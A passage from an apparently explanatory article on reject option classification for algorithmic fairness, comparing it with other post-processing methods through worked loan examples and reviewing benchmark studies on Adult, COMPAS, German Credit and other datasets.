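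A much better pair should have been available for Adult by sex. Keeping the cut-off at 0.27 for men and lowering it for women could have reduced the gap on the validation data from 37 points to 5. Women make up about a third of the dataset, so the classifier would predict a high income for roughly an extra 11% of all people. Even if all these predictions were wrong, the false positive rate would rise by about 14 points and balanced accuracy would fall by about 7, from 0.75 to 0.68. The pair that the search returned scored only 0.61 on the same data. The most likely explanation is that the demonstration never properly tried cut-offs below 0.5. If so, its figures for Adult are weak evidence of how much balanced accuracy must fall to narrow the gap.

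### Miscalibrated and bunched scores

Scores can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for one group. Suppose 1,000 applicants score 0.45 and 450 of them repay, as predicted. If 200 of the applicants are disadvantaged and only 60 of those repay, their repayment rate is 30%, while the advantaged group's is 390/800, or 49%. The bank can detect this by comparing the groups' repayment rates within each part of the band.

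A full search partly protects against inaccurate scores, because it tests every pair of cut-off and band width against recorded outcomes and can compensate for a group whose scores are all too high or too low. A bank that adopts θ = 0.6 without a search lacks this protection. McConvey and colleagues had added synthetic examples of the rarer class to their training data, which can distort the probabilities, so they recalibrated the scores on real records, separately for domestic and international students. They did not recalibrate separately by age or gender, so the scores may still be inaccurate for some of those groups.

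The rule also does little if hardly anyone scores near the cut-off. Counting the people in the band shows in advance how much the rule can narrow the gap. If 1% of the disadvantaged group scores between 0.4 and 0.5, and 1% of the advantaged group between 0.5 and 0.6, setting θ to 0.6 narrows the gap by 2 points. To narrow it further, the bank would have to widen the band until it reversed decisions with scores near 0 or 1. A chosen margin close to the largest allowed is a sign that this has happened. The Alan Turing Institute lists a related limitation, which is that the method cannot correct bias in confident predictions outside the band.

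### Small samples and changing applicants

German Credit has only 1,000 records, so the demonstration's validation set contains 150 people, of whom about 30 are in the younger group. With so few people, chance can move the measured gap by 20 points in either direction, so meeting a tolerance of 5 points is weak evidence that the true gap is that small. To measure a gap to within 5 points with 95% confidence, a bank may need about 770 people from each group. The problem is worse for equal opportunity, which uses only the people in the favourable class. When the demonstration targeted that measure on German Credit by age, the search left a gap of 2 points on the validation data, but on the test data the gap rose from 36 points to 43.

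*FaiREE* (2022) cites earlier findings that post-processing methods perform poorly on small samples, and adds that the guarantees for many group-specific cut-offs assume unlimited data or particular distributions. Zeng and colleagues prove that estimating the cut-offs from a limited sample can add errors beyond those caused by the fairness requirement itself. The effect on the gap is small with a dataset as large as Adult. When they repeated their experiment 1,000 times with a tolerated gap of 10 points, the gap averaged 9.6 points and typically varied by only 0.3.

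A bank with few records can aim for a stricter limit on the gap in the validation data than it needs, for instance 2 points instead of 5. It should also report the gap on the test data with its uncertainty.

Even a well-chosen pair can stop working when the applicants change. Suppose a recession lowers every score by 0.05 in the earlier example, where the cut-offs are 0.34 and 0.54. If 15% of disadvantaged applicants used to score between 0.34 and 0.39, and 5% of advantaged applicants between 0.54 and 0.59, the gap widens by 10 percentage points. *fairmodels* warns that fairness results may not carry over to data that differ from the original sample, and recommends checking them on a separate test set.

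A random split of old records can't show such changes, because it puts the same mix of years into every set. The Ontario records cover 2008 to 2023, and international enrolment at the province's colleges grew sixfold between 2009 and 2019. McConvey and colleagues split these records at random, so their test doesn't show how well a cut-off and band width chosen in one year would work in the next. Holding out the most recent year for testing would show this.

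Once the rule is in use, the bank can track selection rates and the share of applicants in the band every month, without waiting for loans to mature. Checking accuracy is harder because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused, including every advantaged applicant in the band, would have repaid.

The rule may also flag more people than staff can handle. At the Ontario college, it raised the share of domestic students predicted to fail from 24.4% to 28.7%, or by about 1,050 students in the test data. McConvey and colleagues estimate that advisers can realistically handle 8% to 25% of students.

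### More than two groups

The rule divides people into one disadvantaged and one advantaged group, which can widen some gaps when an attribute has more than two groups. At the college, the code treated only the smallest group for each attribute as disadvantaged. For gender, that was students whose gender was unknown, so the rule lowered the predicted success rates of both women and men. Women's rate fell from 87.8% to 84.5% and men's from 77.0% to 72.4%, which widened the gap between them from 10.8 to 12.1 points. The gap between students under 25 and those aged 25 to 35 grew from 12.8 to 15.3 points for the same reason.

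Pooling groups causes a similar problem. A MathWorks example uses the credit ratings of companies in 12 industries, treating two highly rated industries as the advantaged group and pooling the other ten. The search kept the difference between the two pools within half a point on the validation data. On the test data, however, companies in one of the ten industries were predicted a good rating 99.7% as often as those in the best-rated industry before the adjustment, but 96.1% as often afterwards. The search did not prevent this because its limit applied only to the pools, not to individual industries.

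Overlapping attributes are harder still. If a bank applies the rule first by sex and then by race, a black man with a score in both bands is refused in the first step and approved in the second, and the order decides his loan. Equal rates for each attribute can also conceal gaps between combinations:

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Black | 40% | 60% | 50% |
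| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When the four combinations of sex and race contain equal numbers of people, loan rates don't differ by sex or by race, even though white women and black men get loans much less often than white men and black women.

Defrance and colleagues found no clear statement in the documentation for AIF360's original version of how it handles several attributes. The scikit-learn version forms all combinations, according to its documentation, but the user still has to merge the four combinations into two groups. A bank that wants similar rates in all four would need a separate cut-off for each, and enough records from the smallest combination to choose its cut-off.

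## How it differs from other post-processing methods

Measures such as the selection-rate gap are averages over a group, so changing almost anyone's decision can help improve them, as *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* points out. Reject option classification changes decisions near the cut-off, whereas other post-processing methods change different people's decisions, and some choose those people at random.

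An invented example of a bank with 200 applicants in each group shows the differences. The bank's scores are calibrated, and its cut-off is 0.5. No two applicants have exactly the same score, so a cut-off can separate applicants in the same row of the table.

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay | Classifier's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | about 0.9 | 100 | 90 | approve |
| Advantaged | about 0.6 | 40 | 24 | approve |
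| Advantaged | about 0.1 | 60 | 6 | refuse |
| Disadvantaged | about 0.9 | 60 | 54 | approve |
| Disadvantaged | about 0.4 | 40 | 16 | refuse |
| Disadvantaged | about 0.1 | 100 | 10 | refuse |

The classifier is right 84% of the time. It approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group. Among people who would repay, it approves 95% of the advantaged group and 67.5% of the disadvantaged group. Among people who would default, it approves 32.5% and 5%, respectively.

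The next table shows whose decisions four methods change. The last two methods use chance, so their figures are averages.

| | Reject option classification, θ = 0.65 | Group-specific cut-offs for equal opportunity | Equalised odds, from decisions only | Calibrated equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, 0.9 | – | – | 22 refused | – |
| Advantaged, 0.6 | 40 refused | 15 refused | 9 refused | – |
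| Advantaged, 0.1 | – | – | – | 30 approved |
| Disadvantaged, 0.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Disadvantaged, 0.4 | 40 approved | 40 approved | 9 approved | – |
| Disadvantaged, 0.1 | – | – | 22 approved | – |
| Accuracy afterwards | 80% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Selection-rate gap (40 points before) | 0 | 12.5 | 10 | 55 |
| Gap in true positive rates (27.5 points before) | −12.5 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

### Group-specific cut-offs

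The simplest alternative is to choose each group's cut-off freely. To equalise selection rates, the bank ranks the applicants within each group and approves the same share of each. If it approves the top 100 in each group, it makes the same 80 changes as reject option classification.

Equal opportunity needs different cut-offs for the two groups. The bank can lower the disadvantaged group's cut-off to approve everyone scoring around 0.4, and raise the advantaged group's cut-off to refuse the 15 lowest scorers around 0.6. It then approves 87.5% of good borrowers in both groups. It could also refuse all 40 advantaged applicants around 0.6 and approve only 15 disadvantaged ones around 0.4, which makes both rates 75%. The two options are equally accurate, but the first adds 25 loans and the second removes 25, so a bank that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the first.

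With one cut-off per group, the bank can usually meet only one such measure exactly. Each possible cut-off gives a group one true positive rate and one false positive rate, and plotting these pairs gives the group's receiver operating characteristic curve, the other meaning of "ROC". The bank can equalise both rates only where the two groups' curves meet. In the example, the cut-offs for equal opportunity also happen to make both groups' false positive rates 25%.

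### Equalised odds by mixing decisions at random

Hardt and colleagues randomise some decisions to satisfy equalised odds when the groups' ROC curves do not meet at a useful point. One version of their method needs only the classifier's decisions, not its scores, which suits a bank whose vendor supplies just "approve" or "refuse". The bank chooses four probabilities of final approval, one for each combination of group and original decision. Finding the four that minimise errors while equalising true and false positive rates is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The bank needs recorded outcomes to find these probabilities, but to apply them it needs only each applicant's group and original decision.

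In the example, the best solution reverses each approval of an advantaged applicant and each refusal of a disadvantaged applicant with a probability of 22%. This gives both groups a true positive rate of 74.5% and a false positive rate of 25.5%. But the method treats an approved applicant with a score of 0.6 the same as one with a score of 0.9. About 22 advantaged applicants with scores around 0.9 lose their loans, and about 22 disadvantaged applicants with scores around 0.1 get one.

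If the bank has scores, it can instead mix two cut-offs within a group, refusing everyone below the lower one, approving everyone above the higher one, and deciding at random in between. In the ten-person example from *Post-processing Algorithms*, a cut-off of 0.7 for citizens approves four of the five in the favourable class and wrongly approves nobody. The classifier ranks non-citizens, the disadvantaged group, perfectly. The same cut-off would approve only person 4, who has a score of 0.72 and is the only non-citizen in the favourable class. To match the citizens' true positive rate of 80%, the rule has to refuse person 4 one time in five, even though this person deserves the benefit.

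This happens because the method can make decisions worse for the group that the classifier predicts well, but cannot make decisions for the other group better than its scores allow. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because poor predictions for any group then hurt the decision maker, who has a reason to collect better data about that group. Equal opportunity on its own does not require randomised decisions unless many people share a score.

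### Withholding information from one group

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) proposes calibrated equalised odds, a method that changes scores instead of decisions and keeps the scores calibrated within each group. If a person uses the scores to make decisions, a score of 0.6 should mean the same thing in both groups. Otherwise a judge reading risk scores would have an incentive to take a defendant's race into account.

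Calibrated scores generally cannot satisfy equalised odds, so Pleiss and colleagues require only one measure of error to be equal between groups. One such measure is the average of 1 − score among people who would repay, which measures how far the classifier underrates good borrowers. In the example, it is 0.20 for the advantaged group and 0.30 for the disadvantaged group. Pleiss and colleagues assume that nobody can improve the predictions for the group with the higher error, so they raise the error of the other group. Each member of the group with the lower error has a probability α of receiving the group's base rate instead of their own score.

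The advantaged group's base rate is 0.60. If everyone in it received that score, its cost would be 0.40. The method therefore needs

α = (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.5.

A random half of the advantaged group now has a score of 0.6, and the scores remain calibrated because about 60% of that half would repay.

This equalises the average scores of good borrowers, but not their chances of getting a loan. If the bank still uses a cut-off of 0.5, everyone with the new score gets a loan, including about 30 advantaged applicants who had scored around 0.1, 27 of whom would default. The selection-rate gap grows from 40 to 55 points, so the method can make a bank's decisions more unequal even when it equalises good borrowers' average scores exactly.

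The method has no solution if the disadvantaged group's cost is above 0.40, because replacing every advantaged applicant's score would still not raise the advantaged group's cost enough. Pleiss and colleagues found no solution on COMPAS when they tried to equalise false positives between black and white defendants. On Adult a solution existed, but equalising false negatives between men and women increased the difference in false positives.

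They acknowledge that the method achieves equality only by making predictions worse for one group, and that it uses "coin tosses" to pick which people in that group are affected. They also prove that, under their assumptions, no other method can achieve both calibration and equal error rates with fewer errors. They suggest that users may have to choose between the two, and that better data on the group whose predictions were less accurate to begin with would help more than choosing either.

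### What each method needs

| | Can meet exactly | Needs | Uses chance | Can reverse confident decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option classification | one measure, if scores are not bunched | scores | no | only with a wide band |
| Group-specific cut-offs | one measure, if scores are not bunched | scores | no | only if the gap is large |
| Equalised odds, from decisions | both error rates | decisions | yes | yes |
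| Equalised odds, from scores | both error rates | scores | usually | sometimes |
| Calibrated equalised odds | one average error cost | calibrated scores | yes | yes |

All of these methods use each applicant's group when the bank makes the decision. Leaf relabelling, another form of post-processing, instead changes the decision for everyone at a final branch of a decision tree, whatever their group. *Post-processing Algorithms* gives an example with ten people in each group. One branch contains two people from the disadvantaged group and one from the advantaged group, and only one of the three belongs to the favourable class. Approving all three narrows the selection-rate gap by 10 percentage points and lowers accuracy by 5. The bank can also narrow the gap by refusing everyone in a branch where the advantaged group is overrepresented.

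### The most accurate fair classifier

Several theorems identify the rule that makes the fewest errors for a given fairness target. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove that group-specific cut-offs are optimal for either equal selection rates or equal false positive rates. They assume that the scores are the true probabilities and that no large set of people shares a score.

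For selection rates, whatever share of each group the bank approves, it does best by approving the highest scorers in that group. For false positive rates, suppose the bank approves some people while refusing others in the same group with higher scores. Because higher scorers default less often, the bank could drop some of the lower scorers and approve a larger number of higher scorers without approving any more defaulters. The additional borrowers all repay, so the original rule was not optimal.

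Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated the effects of such a rule in Broward County, using data on 3,377 defendants and assuming that 30% of them are detained. A single cut-off detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Equalising these rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and 17% of those detained would be people who would be released under the single cut-off. They point out that a single cut-off is equal in another sense, because it holds everyone to the same standard.

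Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, extend the theory to equal opportunity and to targets that only narrow a gap. Unlike reject option classification, their approach also covers the case where the bank does not know an applicant's group. The optimal cut-off then depends on the probability, estimated from the other columns, that the applicant belongs to the advantaged group. For example, with equal-sized groups, a rule might use a cut-off of 0.60 for applicants known to be in the advantaged group and 0.40 for those known to be in the disadvantaged group. An applicant with a 75% chance of being in the advantaged group would then face a cut-off of 0.55.

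When the goal is equal selection rates, reject option classification matches the optimal rule only if the groups are the same size, the scores are the true probabilities and the band is centred on the break-even score. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* gives a better rule for groups of different sizes, which is no harder to tune because a single number, t, sets both cut-offs. As t rises, the selection rate of the initially favoured group minus that of the other group never increases, so the bank can find the right t by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

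Equal opportunity almost always requires unequal margins, even when the groups are the same size. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, give the exact cut-offs. Let A be the share of all applicants who are advantaged and would repay, and D the share who are disadvantaged and would repay. The best cut-offs are

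A/(2A − t) for the advantaged group and D/(2D + t) for the disadvantaged group.

In the example, A is 120/400 = 0.3 and D is 80/400 = 0.2.

| t | Advantaged cut-off | Disadvantaged cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.545 | 0.444 |
| 0.10 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 0.15 | 0.667 | 0.364 |

The two cut-offs are equally far from 0.5 only at t = 0.10. If they are set to θ and 1−θ, the band is optimal for equal opportunity only when θ/(1−θ) equals A/D, the ratio of the numbers of good borrowers in the two groups. That ratio is 1.5 here, so θ = 0.6. If the two groups had the same number of good borrowers, no band with equal margins would be optimal at any width.

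Zeng and colleagues also cover the case where many people have the same score. The optimal rule may then have to choose among them at random, which reject option classification never does. A bank that won't choose at random has to accept a gap between groups slightly above or below its target.

### Changing fewer decisions

Recent papers focus more on how many decisions a method changes. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) cites a finding by Krco and colleagues that some fairness methods change more predictions than necessary to achieve similar accuracy and fairness. Inconsistent decisions can reduce users' trust, and experts who tested the old model may have to test the new one from the beginning. *BiasGuard* (2025) reports that in four of five experiments, its method changed the fewest decisions of the post-processing methods compared.

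In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) aim to reduce four gaps between groups to about 5 points at once: selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates, and the share of approved people who belong to the favourable class. Their method first finds the most accurate combination of error rates that meets all four limits, then produces those rates by combining group-specific cut-offs with random changes to decisions.

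| | COMPAS, two groups | ACSIncome, five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% → 61% | 79% → 69% |
| Selection-rate gap, in points | 28 → 5 | 25 → 5 |
| Reported share of decisions changed | 6% | 3% |

ACSIncome is a newer, larger set of American census data on incomes. Accuracy cannot fall by 10 points if only 3% of decisions change, so the reported share must leave out most of the decisions that the new cut-offs changed and count mainly the random changes made afterwards. The total number of people affected must be much higher.

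Most of the accuracy loss comes from the fairness limits, because even a rule chosen with knowledge of the test outcomes did hardly better. The limits also increased a different inequality. On ACSIncome, the gap between groups in the share of refused people who belonged to the favourable class grew from 8 to 23 points. Jiang and Dobriban note that their random changes can affect anyone, and suggest that future methods could restrict them to part of the population. Reject option classification already restricts its changes to people near the cut-off.

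### More than two classes or groups

*Fairness-Aware Post-Processing in Supervised Classification* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Courtain and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods that also work with more than two classes, provided that one class is the preferred outcome. The first changes the scores as little as possible while removing their correlation with group membership. However, groups with equal average scores can still have different selection rates. The second method, optimal swapping, changes decisions directly until the selection rates are close enough, aiming for the smallest total departure from the original scores.

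With two classes and equal-sized groups, the changes that depart least from the classifier's predictions are those nearest the cut-off, so optimal swapping should affect the same 80 people in the example as reject option classification. The methods differ when a bank can offer a full loan, a smaller loan or nothing. An applicant with scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 for these options is nearly tied between the first two, so moving them from a full loan to a smaller one departs little from the classifier's prediction. With three options, a band around 0.5 has no clear meaning. Optimal swapping doesn't need recorded outcomes either, but it processes a whole set of applicants at once, so one person's decision can depend on who else is in the set.

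*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) finds that, with several protected attributes, the optimal rule still adjusts the cut-off, but by an amount that varies from person to person. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) observes that most post-processing methods are limited to classification and often to particular fairness measures. It describes FRAPPÉ, a more general framework that adds a correction to a model's predictions and penalises both unfairness and large departures from the original predictions. The user sets the balance between the two penalties, much as θ sets the width of the band in reject option classification, but FRAPPÉ's correction isn't limited to uncertain cases.

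## Results on benchmark datasets

Researchers have tested reject option classification against other fairness methods on public datasets since 2012. It ranked first of seven methods at removing bias in one comparison and about eleventh of seventeen at preserving accuracy in another. Both rankings depend on which cut-offs the researchers compared, so neither is conclusive.

### The inventors' own tests

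Kamiran and colleagues tested the plain rule and ensemble rejection, which date from 2012, together with situational rejection, which they added in 2018. They split the records into ten parts and tested on each part a classifier trained on the other nine. Raising θ from 0.5 to about 0.9 gave them a curve of accuracy against the selection-rate gap. These are the highest accuracies at a gap of 5 points:

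| | Records | Their methods | Earlier methods | Extra correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American crime data | 1,994 | 77% | 67% | about 199 |
| Dutch census of 2001 | 15,150 | 79.2% | 78.1% | about 167 |
| Adult | 16,281 | 84.8% | 84.5% | about 49 |

The lead is large only on the smallest dataset. The figures are also the best points on a plot, chosen after the results were known, whereas a bank has to choose its classifier and θ beforehand. Kamiran and colleagues could try many values of θ with several classifiers. They say the earlier methods had no comparable control. Their method therefore had more chances of a good result.

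Kamiran and colleagues compared their reject option rule with methods from five earlier works. Some of these methods changed the training data, and others modified one kind of classifier, such as naive Bayes or a decision tree. The decision-tree method, which relabels leaves, comes closest to post-processing. The comparison did not include equalised odds, calibrated equalised odds or freely chosen group-specific cut-offs. It also left out a similar method by Fish and colleagues that shifts the decision boundary, although Kamiran and colleagues mention it. The tests are therefore evidence that the rule beats some methods that need retraining, but they provide almost no evidence about how it compares with other post-processing methods.

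Further tests dealt with gaps that can be explained without discrimination. Suppose 80% of women and 40% of men apply to a medical programme that admits 20% of its applicants, and everyone else applies to a programme that admits 60%. Each programme admits men and women at the same rate, yet the university admits 28% of women and 44% of men overall. The measure in these tests subtracts the 16 points explained by the choice of programme, leaving no unexplained gap.

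On the Adult dataset, the three methods brought the unexplained gap close to zero whichever reasonable explanation Kamiran and colleagues chose, such as age or working hours. The methods were about as accurate as earlier models trained separately for each explanation. On the Dutch census, the plain rule and situational rejection were slightly less accurate than the earlier models, but those models left an unexplained gap of around 10 points.

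But the rule does not use the explanation. If the university in the example used the rule to equalise overall admission rates, it would have to favour women within at least one programme, and the unexplained gap would become negative. If one setting removes nearly all of the unexplained gap whichever of several explanations is used, those explanations probably accounted for little of the original gap.

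### Forty models from Kaggle

Biswas and Rajan (2020), in *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, took 40 highly rated models from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share code and compete. There were eight models for each of five datasets. They applied seven methods from AIF360 to every model, averaged the results over ten random splits of the data, and ranked the methods by the sum of seven bias measures. Five of the seven methods had these mean ranks, where 1 is best:

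| | Acts on | Ten least biased models | Ten most biased models | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option classification | decisions | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.93 |
| Adversarial debiasing | training | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |
| Reweighing | training data | 2.1 | 4.5 | 3.03 |
| Calibrated equalised odds | scores | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.33 |
| Equalised odds | decisions | 5.8 | 2.8 | 5.18 |

Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier against a second model that predicts each person's group from the classifier's output. Reweighing gives some training records more weight than others, so that group and outcome are no longer linked.

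Reject option classification has the best average by a small margin. It came first for 15 models, but eight of these are the models for the Titanic dataset, which records who survived the 1912 shipwreck. For these eight, it cut the average gap in predicted survival between the sexes from 70 percentage points to 4, and average accuracy fell from 81% to 65%. About 62% of the passengers in the dataset died, so predicting death for everyone would have been nearly as accurate. Women did survive far more often than men, so it is hard to see what unfairness the method was correcting.

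The ranking also favours methods that equalise selection rates. Two of the seven measures compare these rates, one as a difference and one as the logarithm of a ratio. The logarithmic measure reached about 2 on the Titanic dataset, where no other measure exceeded 0.81, so it contributed the most to the sum.

According to the results table, reject option classification lowered the total bias of 29 models, including all 16 on Adult and Titanic but only two of the eight on Home Credit, a large set of loan applications. The Home Credit figures look unreliable because the table lists selection-rate gaps of 72 to 100 percentage points for five of the models but below 9 for the other three, which were trained on the same data.

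One of the three post-processing methods ranked first for 21 models, and accuracy fell for all of them, by 7.5% on average. Biswas and Rajan suggest using the next-best method when the loss of accuracy is large. They generally prefer to change the training data, because reweighing did not reduce accuracy wherever it ranked first.

### Seventeen settings on eight tasks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, ran a much larger comparison of 12 methods, some with several possible targets, for 17 settings in total. They used eight tasks from five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and an American survey of medical spending. For each task they trained seven kinds of model, including four neural networks, and repeated everything 50 times with new random splits.

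Each number below is a mean rank among the 17 settings, so lower is better. The first three columns show reject option classification with different targets.

| | Target: selection rates | Target: true and false positive rates | Target: true positive rates | Equalised odds | Calibrated equalised odds (three settings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 11 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 6 to 8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 6 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 10 to 12 |
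| Selection-rate gap | 4 | 10 | 11 | 6 | 11 to 14 |
| Average gap in true and false positive rates | 7 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 10 to 15 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 11 to 14 |

Reject option classification reduced the selection-rate gap more than any other post-processing method in the study when selection rates were its target. With either of the other targets, its rank on this gap dropped to 10 or 11. Equalised odds did better on gaps in error rates, which it is designed to reduce. Calibrated equalised odds kept more accuracy than the other two methods but did the least for fairness.

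These methods were designed for different purposes. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), another comparison of fairness methods, describes the rule of Kamiran, Karim and Zhang as enforcing equal selection rates, while the other two methods target errors. A low rank on another measure is therefore of little use to a bank that wants equal selection rates.

Reject option classification ranked slightly better on the gap in true positive rates between groups when it was tuned to both error rates than when it was tuned to true positive rates alone. Sampling noise may explain this, because the true positive rate is calculated only from people in the favourable class. Chen and colleagues also describe splitting the data into training and test records, with no third set for choosing the band.

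Ranks do not show how large a difference is. Chen and colleagues also tested whether each change from the original model was statistically significant. Only seven of the 17 settings significantly improved fairness in more than half of the cases. These included reject option classification tuned to selection rates and equalised odds, but not reject option classification with its other two targets or calibrated equalised odds.

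### Why accuracy and balanced accuracy disagree

Reject option classification ranks 2nd for balanced accuracy but 11th for accuracy, the strangest result in the table. This is probably mostly because Chen and colleagues used the AIF360 search, which maximises balanced accuracy. The search tends to produce cut-offs near the share of people in the favourable class (25% on Adult, 17% on the medical data and 13% on the bank data), whereas the unadjusted models use 0.5. On these datasets, reject option classification therefore both treats the groups differently and gives far more people the favourable outcome.

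This can be checked using results from Biswas and Rajan, who also used AIF360. For one of their Adult models, they report the accuracy, the selection-rate gap between races and the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of favourable predictions that are correct. About 24% of people in their version of Adult have high incomes. The last three rows are calculated from these figures and are approximate because the published numbers are averages.

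| | Original model | After reject option classification |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.9% | 80.5% |
| F1 score | 0.712 | 0.683 |
| Selection-rate gap | 10.2 points | 4.4 points |
| High earners classified correctly | 67% | 87% |
| Low earners classified correctly | 93% | 78% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 83% |

Accuracy fell by 6 points, while balanced accuracy rose by about 3. The adjusted model correctly identifies many more of the high earners, which required cut-offs well below 0.5. A bank that lowered the cut-off for everyone, for reasons unrelated to fairness, would see much the same fall in accuracy, so most of the fall appears to come from the lower cut-offs rather than from balancing outcomes between groups.

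To isolate how much performance is lost by making the model fairer, the researchers could have compared the adjusted model with the original at the original's best cut-off for balanced accuracy, or run the search with accuracy as its target. Neither study reports doing either.

The explanation fits the selection-rate setting less well, as that setting ranked only sixth for balanced accuracy. Equal selection rates are a harder requirement when the groups' base rates differ, and meeting it lowers balanced accuracy too.

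The search can also fail outright. Biswas and Rajan's table ranks reject option classification first for another Adult model, with an accuracy of 26.1% and an F1 score of 0.40. Predicting a high income for everyone would give about 24% and 0.39, so the gap closed because nearly everyone received the favourable prediction. The paper is inconsistent about this model. One passage gives 26.1% as the loss of accuracy, and another seems to attribute the result to adversarial debiasing.

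### Comparison with random replacement

Making a classifier less accurate is an easy way to shrink the gap in favourable outcomes between groups. Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use this as a minimum standard for fairness methods in *Fairea*. They replace a random share of a model's predictions with the majority class, such as "low income" on the Adult dataset, and record how accuracy and bias change. A method that loses more accuracy than this random replacement for the same reduction in bias is not worth using.

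The standard is easy to calculate for the selection-rate gap. If a share m of the predictions is replaced, the gap shrinks to 1−m times its original size, and accuracy becomes

(1−m) × original accuracy + m × share of the majority class.

For the Adult model above, reducing the gap from 10.2 to 4.4 points by random replacement means changing 57% of the predictions to "low income". Since 76% of people have low incomes, accuracy would fall to 0.43 × 86.9% + 0.57 × 76%, or about 80.7%. Reject option classification was very slightly less accurate, at 80.5%. However, its balanced accuracy was 83%, compared with about 63% for random replacement. Whether reject option classification failed or improved both fairness and performance therefore depends on which measure is used.

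Predicting the most common outcome for everyone removes the gap in favourable outcomes between groups, and this baseline is harder to beat on accuracy when the classes are more unbalanced. On the bank data, predicting that no client will subscribe to the product is 87% accurate.

Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods and found poor results in 49% of cases. In 15% of cases a method did worse than random replacement, and in 34% it lowered accuracy and increased bias. Chen and colleagues later applied the same standard to 17 settings, using five measures of performance and three of fairness. Across all the settings, both performance and fairness got worse in 25% of cases.

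How often reject option classification made both accuracy and fairness worse depended on whether it was tuned to the fairness measure used to judge it. When Chen and colleagues tuned it to selection rates, accuracy and the selection-rate gap both got worse in only 1.3% of cases, but accuracy and the error-rate gap both got worse in 22.6%. When they tuned it to both error rates, the figures were 32.0% for the selection-rate gap and 17.3% for the error-rate gap. The 17.3% is high for a method judged on the measure it was tuned to. This may be partly because the software lets gaps in opposite directions cancel out, while Chen and colleagues add up their absolute sizes.

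They also counted how often each setting gave the best trade-off of all 17.

| | All eight tasks | Without German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Reject option classification, both error rates | 23% | 15% |
| Reject option classification, true positive rates | 19% | 10% |
| Reject option classification, selection rates | 17% | 12% |
| Equalised odds | 4% | 5% |
| Calibrated equalised odds, best of three settings | 7% | 10% |
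| Fairway | 30% | 25% |

Fairway, the overall winner, removes ambiguous training records and then adjusts the training. The right-hand column averages the published figures for the six tasks that do not use German Credit. That dataset is left out because it has only 1,000 people and an unreliable sex column, and because being "best" on it means little. On its task that uses sex, the shares for all settings add up to about 400%, so about four settings tied for first place on average. Ties are likely because the evaluation method does not rank settings that improve both fairness and performance. Without German Credit, reject option classification still does clearly better than equalised odds, but its lead over calibrated equalised odds nearly disappears. The 10% for calibrated equalised odds comes almost entirely from the bank data, where one of its settings was best in 57% of cases.

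Four of the five performance measures in this count are either less sensitive than accuracy to imbalanced classes or assess something different. One of the four is balanced accuracy, which the AIF360 search maximises, so the count suits reject option classification better than a ranking by accuracy would.

### Letting every method choose its cut-offs

*Reranking individuals* (2024) objects to such comparisons, including the one by Chen and colleagues, because the methods give the favourable outcome to very different shares of people. Organisations usually adjust the cut-off to their needs before using a classifier, and many can't change how many people they accept. A college with 200 places can't use a method that admits 350 people, however high its balanced accuracy. A fairer test would compare the methods with each set to admit 200.

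In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Cruz and Hardt studied the related problem of equalising error rates between groups. They trained more than 11,000 models for 11 tasks on six datasets, some with ordinary training and others with fairness methods that change the data or the training. For each task, they looked for the best trade-offs, where no other model was more accurate without also having less equal error rates. They could match these trade-offs in every case by adjusting the most accurate model's decisions after training.

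This seems to contradict the good results for reweighing and Fairway, but Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons didn't separate the effect of the fairness method from the quality of the underlying model and how strictly the researchers enforced fairness. If one method reached 82% accuracy with a gap of 5 points, starting from a strong model, and another reached 80% with a gap of 2 points, starting from a weaker one, we couldn't tell from these numbers which method was better. Biswas and Rajan, and Chen and colleagues, mostly compared methods at one setting each, so their rankings have this problem.

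Hardt helped to invent the post-processing method that performs so well here, but the result is hard to dismiss because it covers so many models. The result applies only partly to reject option classification. Cruz and Hardt aimed for equal error rates by adjusting the cut-off for each group, with random mixing where necessary. The AIF360 search can find almost any pair of cut-offs that favours the disadvantaged group, so it should match their results where one cut-off per group is enough, but not where random mixing is needed. The original rule, with equal margins around 0.5, would miss most of the best trade-offs.

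### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*BiasGuard* compares its own post-processing method with others, including reject option classification, on five datasets. The method switches each person's recorded group and checks whether the classifier's decision changes. If it does, a generative model creates similar artificial people from the other group, and the method averages their scores with the original one. Compared with the unadjusted classifiers, the gap in error rates fell by 31% and accuracy fell by 0.09%. The paper reports that the method improved fairness more than the existing post-processing methods did.

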